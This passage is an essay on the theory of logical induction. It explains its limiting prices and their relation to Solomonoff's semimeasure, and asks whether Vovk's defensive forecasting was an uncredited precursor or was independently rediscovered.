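Suppose a logical inductor's limiting prices for the first n terms of a computable sequence, such as 1111..., shrank to zero as n grew. A trader could then buy shares of longer and longer strings of 1s for at most 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, risking $1 in all. In the world where the whole sequence is 1s, which always remains plausible, every share pays $1, so the trader would exploit the market. Because a logical inductor can't be exploited, its limiting prices must stay above some positive number, as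 a neutral measure's probabilities must for any computable sequence.

More generally, if the axioms don't refute a sentence and the shortest program that outputs it is k bits long, its limiting price is at least a positive constant times 2^-k, so this lower bound is higher for simpler sentences.

M does not dominate the limiting prices, since for every constant, some string x has a price P(x) larger than that constant times M(x). The proof uses sequences that list the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic in some consistent way. A logical inductor gives the set of all such sequences positive probability. M gives it probability zero, because otherwise a program with access to coin tosses would have some chance of writing down a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which is impossible.

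M can't simply replace a logical inductor. If one listed all sentences, treated their truth values as a sequence, and conditioned M on more axioms each day, the probability that M gives to the axioms so far would shrink towards zero, and the conditional probabilities might then behave badly.

The domination theorem concerns only the limiting prices, so it gives no guarantee about predictions on any particular day.

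### The influences that the authors name

The related-work section of "Logical Induction" (2016) calls the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and others "a key inspiration" for the paper's criterion. It credits Scott Aaronson's case for using computational complexity in philosophy with helping to inspire the polynomial-time limit on bettors. The paper's framework for assigning probabilities to sentences comes from Abram Demski.

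"Logical Induction" also cites Ray Solomonoff as a significant inspiration. In 1964 he proposed predicting a sequence by combining the predictions of all programs, with more weight for simpler ones, and the universal semimeasure developed from this idea. The paper lists Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin among those who extended Solomonoff's theory, citing their 1970 paper. Levin later proved that neutral measures exist, so "Logical Induction" cites one of the people behind the earlier constructions, but for different work.

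In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock used prediction markets to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. According to *Logical Induction*, the paper's own method "bears heavy resemblance" to theirs and can be seen as extending it to all sentences of a formal language.

A simple market shows how betting can combine opinions. Ann has $60 and thinks the chance of rain is 0.9, while Ben has $40 and thinks it is 0.4. Each stakes all their money, divided between rain and dry weather according to their beliefs. Ann puts $54 on rain and Ben puts $16, which is $70 of the $100, so the market's probability of rain is 0.7. If it rains, they share the $100 in proportion to their stakes on rain. Ann then has about $77 and Ben about $23, so her opinion counts for more the next day.

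Garrabrant and colleagues regard it as an important feature of logical induction that a trader needs no opinion about whether the sentences it trades are true. For example, a trader can trade φ against "not not φ" when their prices differ. This distinguishes logical induction from Solomonoff's method, in which each program makes its own predictions. Defensive forecasting shares this feature, however, since Skeptic's stake is also a function of the announced price and he may be testing only whether the forecasts are calibrated.

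The related-work section of the 2016 paper does not name Ville, Shafer, Vovk, Foster or Vohra, and neither does the corresponding section of the shorter account that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2017. The 2016 paper traces back to Pascal the idea that forecasts should be calibrated.

### Precursor or independent rediscovery

At least one reader has suggested that the logical induction paper should have mentioned defensive forecasting as a historical precursor, and the mathematics supports this description. Eleven years before logical induction, Vovk and colleagues described a forecaster who chooses prices that keep a bettor from making money, provided the bettor's strategy is known and continuous. Their theorem is the single-sentence case of MarketMaker's fixed-point lemma. The linear protocols contain MarketMaker's adjustment rule for many sentences. Mixing infinitely many bettors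 with shrinking weights is also an established method in game-theoretic probability.

Both groups explain continuity as a limit on how precisely anyone can measure the prices, and both use it to handle outcomes that depend on their own price.

An earlier construction can resemble logical induction without having influenced it. The sources that "Logical Induction" credits could have led to a similar construction. Dutch book arguments supply the idea of prices that nobody can exploit, complexity theory suggests a limit on the bettors, and Solomonoff's method provides the weighted mixture. Economists had also long used fixed-point theorems to prove that market-clearing prices exist. Defensive forecasting addresses a different problem, in which outcomes arrive after each forecast and there is no need for plausible worlds or budgets. Rediscovery has also happened before in this subject. According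 to Vovk, Levin devised Kakade and Foster's continuous method before they did.

The authors describe their survey as a small sample of a large literature, so the missing names are weak evidence about what they had read. Their treatment of Beygelzimer and colleagues is more informative, because they acknowledged a strong resemblance to that betting market and had no obvious reason to leave out a closer one if they knew of it. They therefore more likely rediscovered the earlier ideas independently, although some may have reached them indirectly through learning theory or the study of random sequences.
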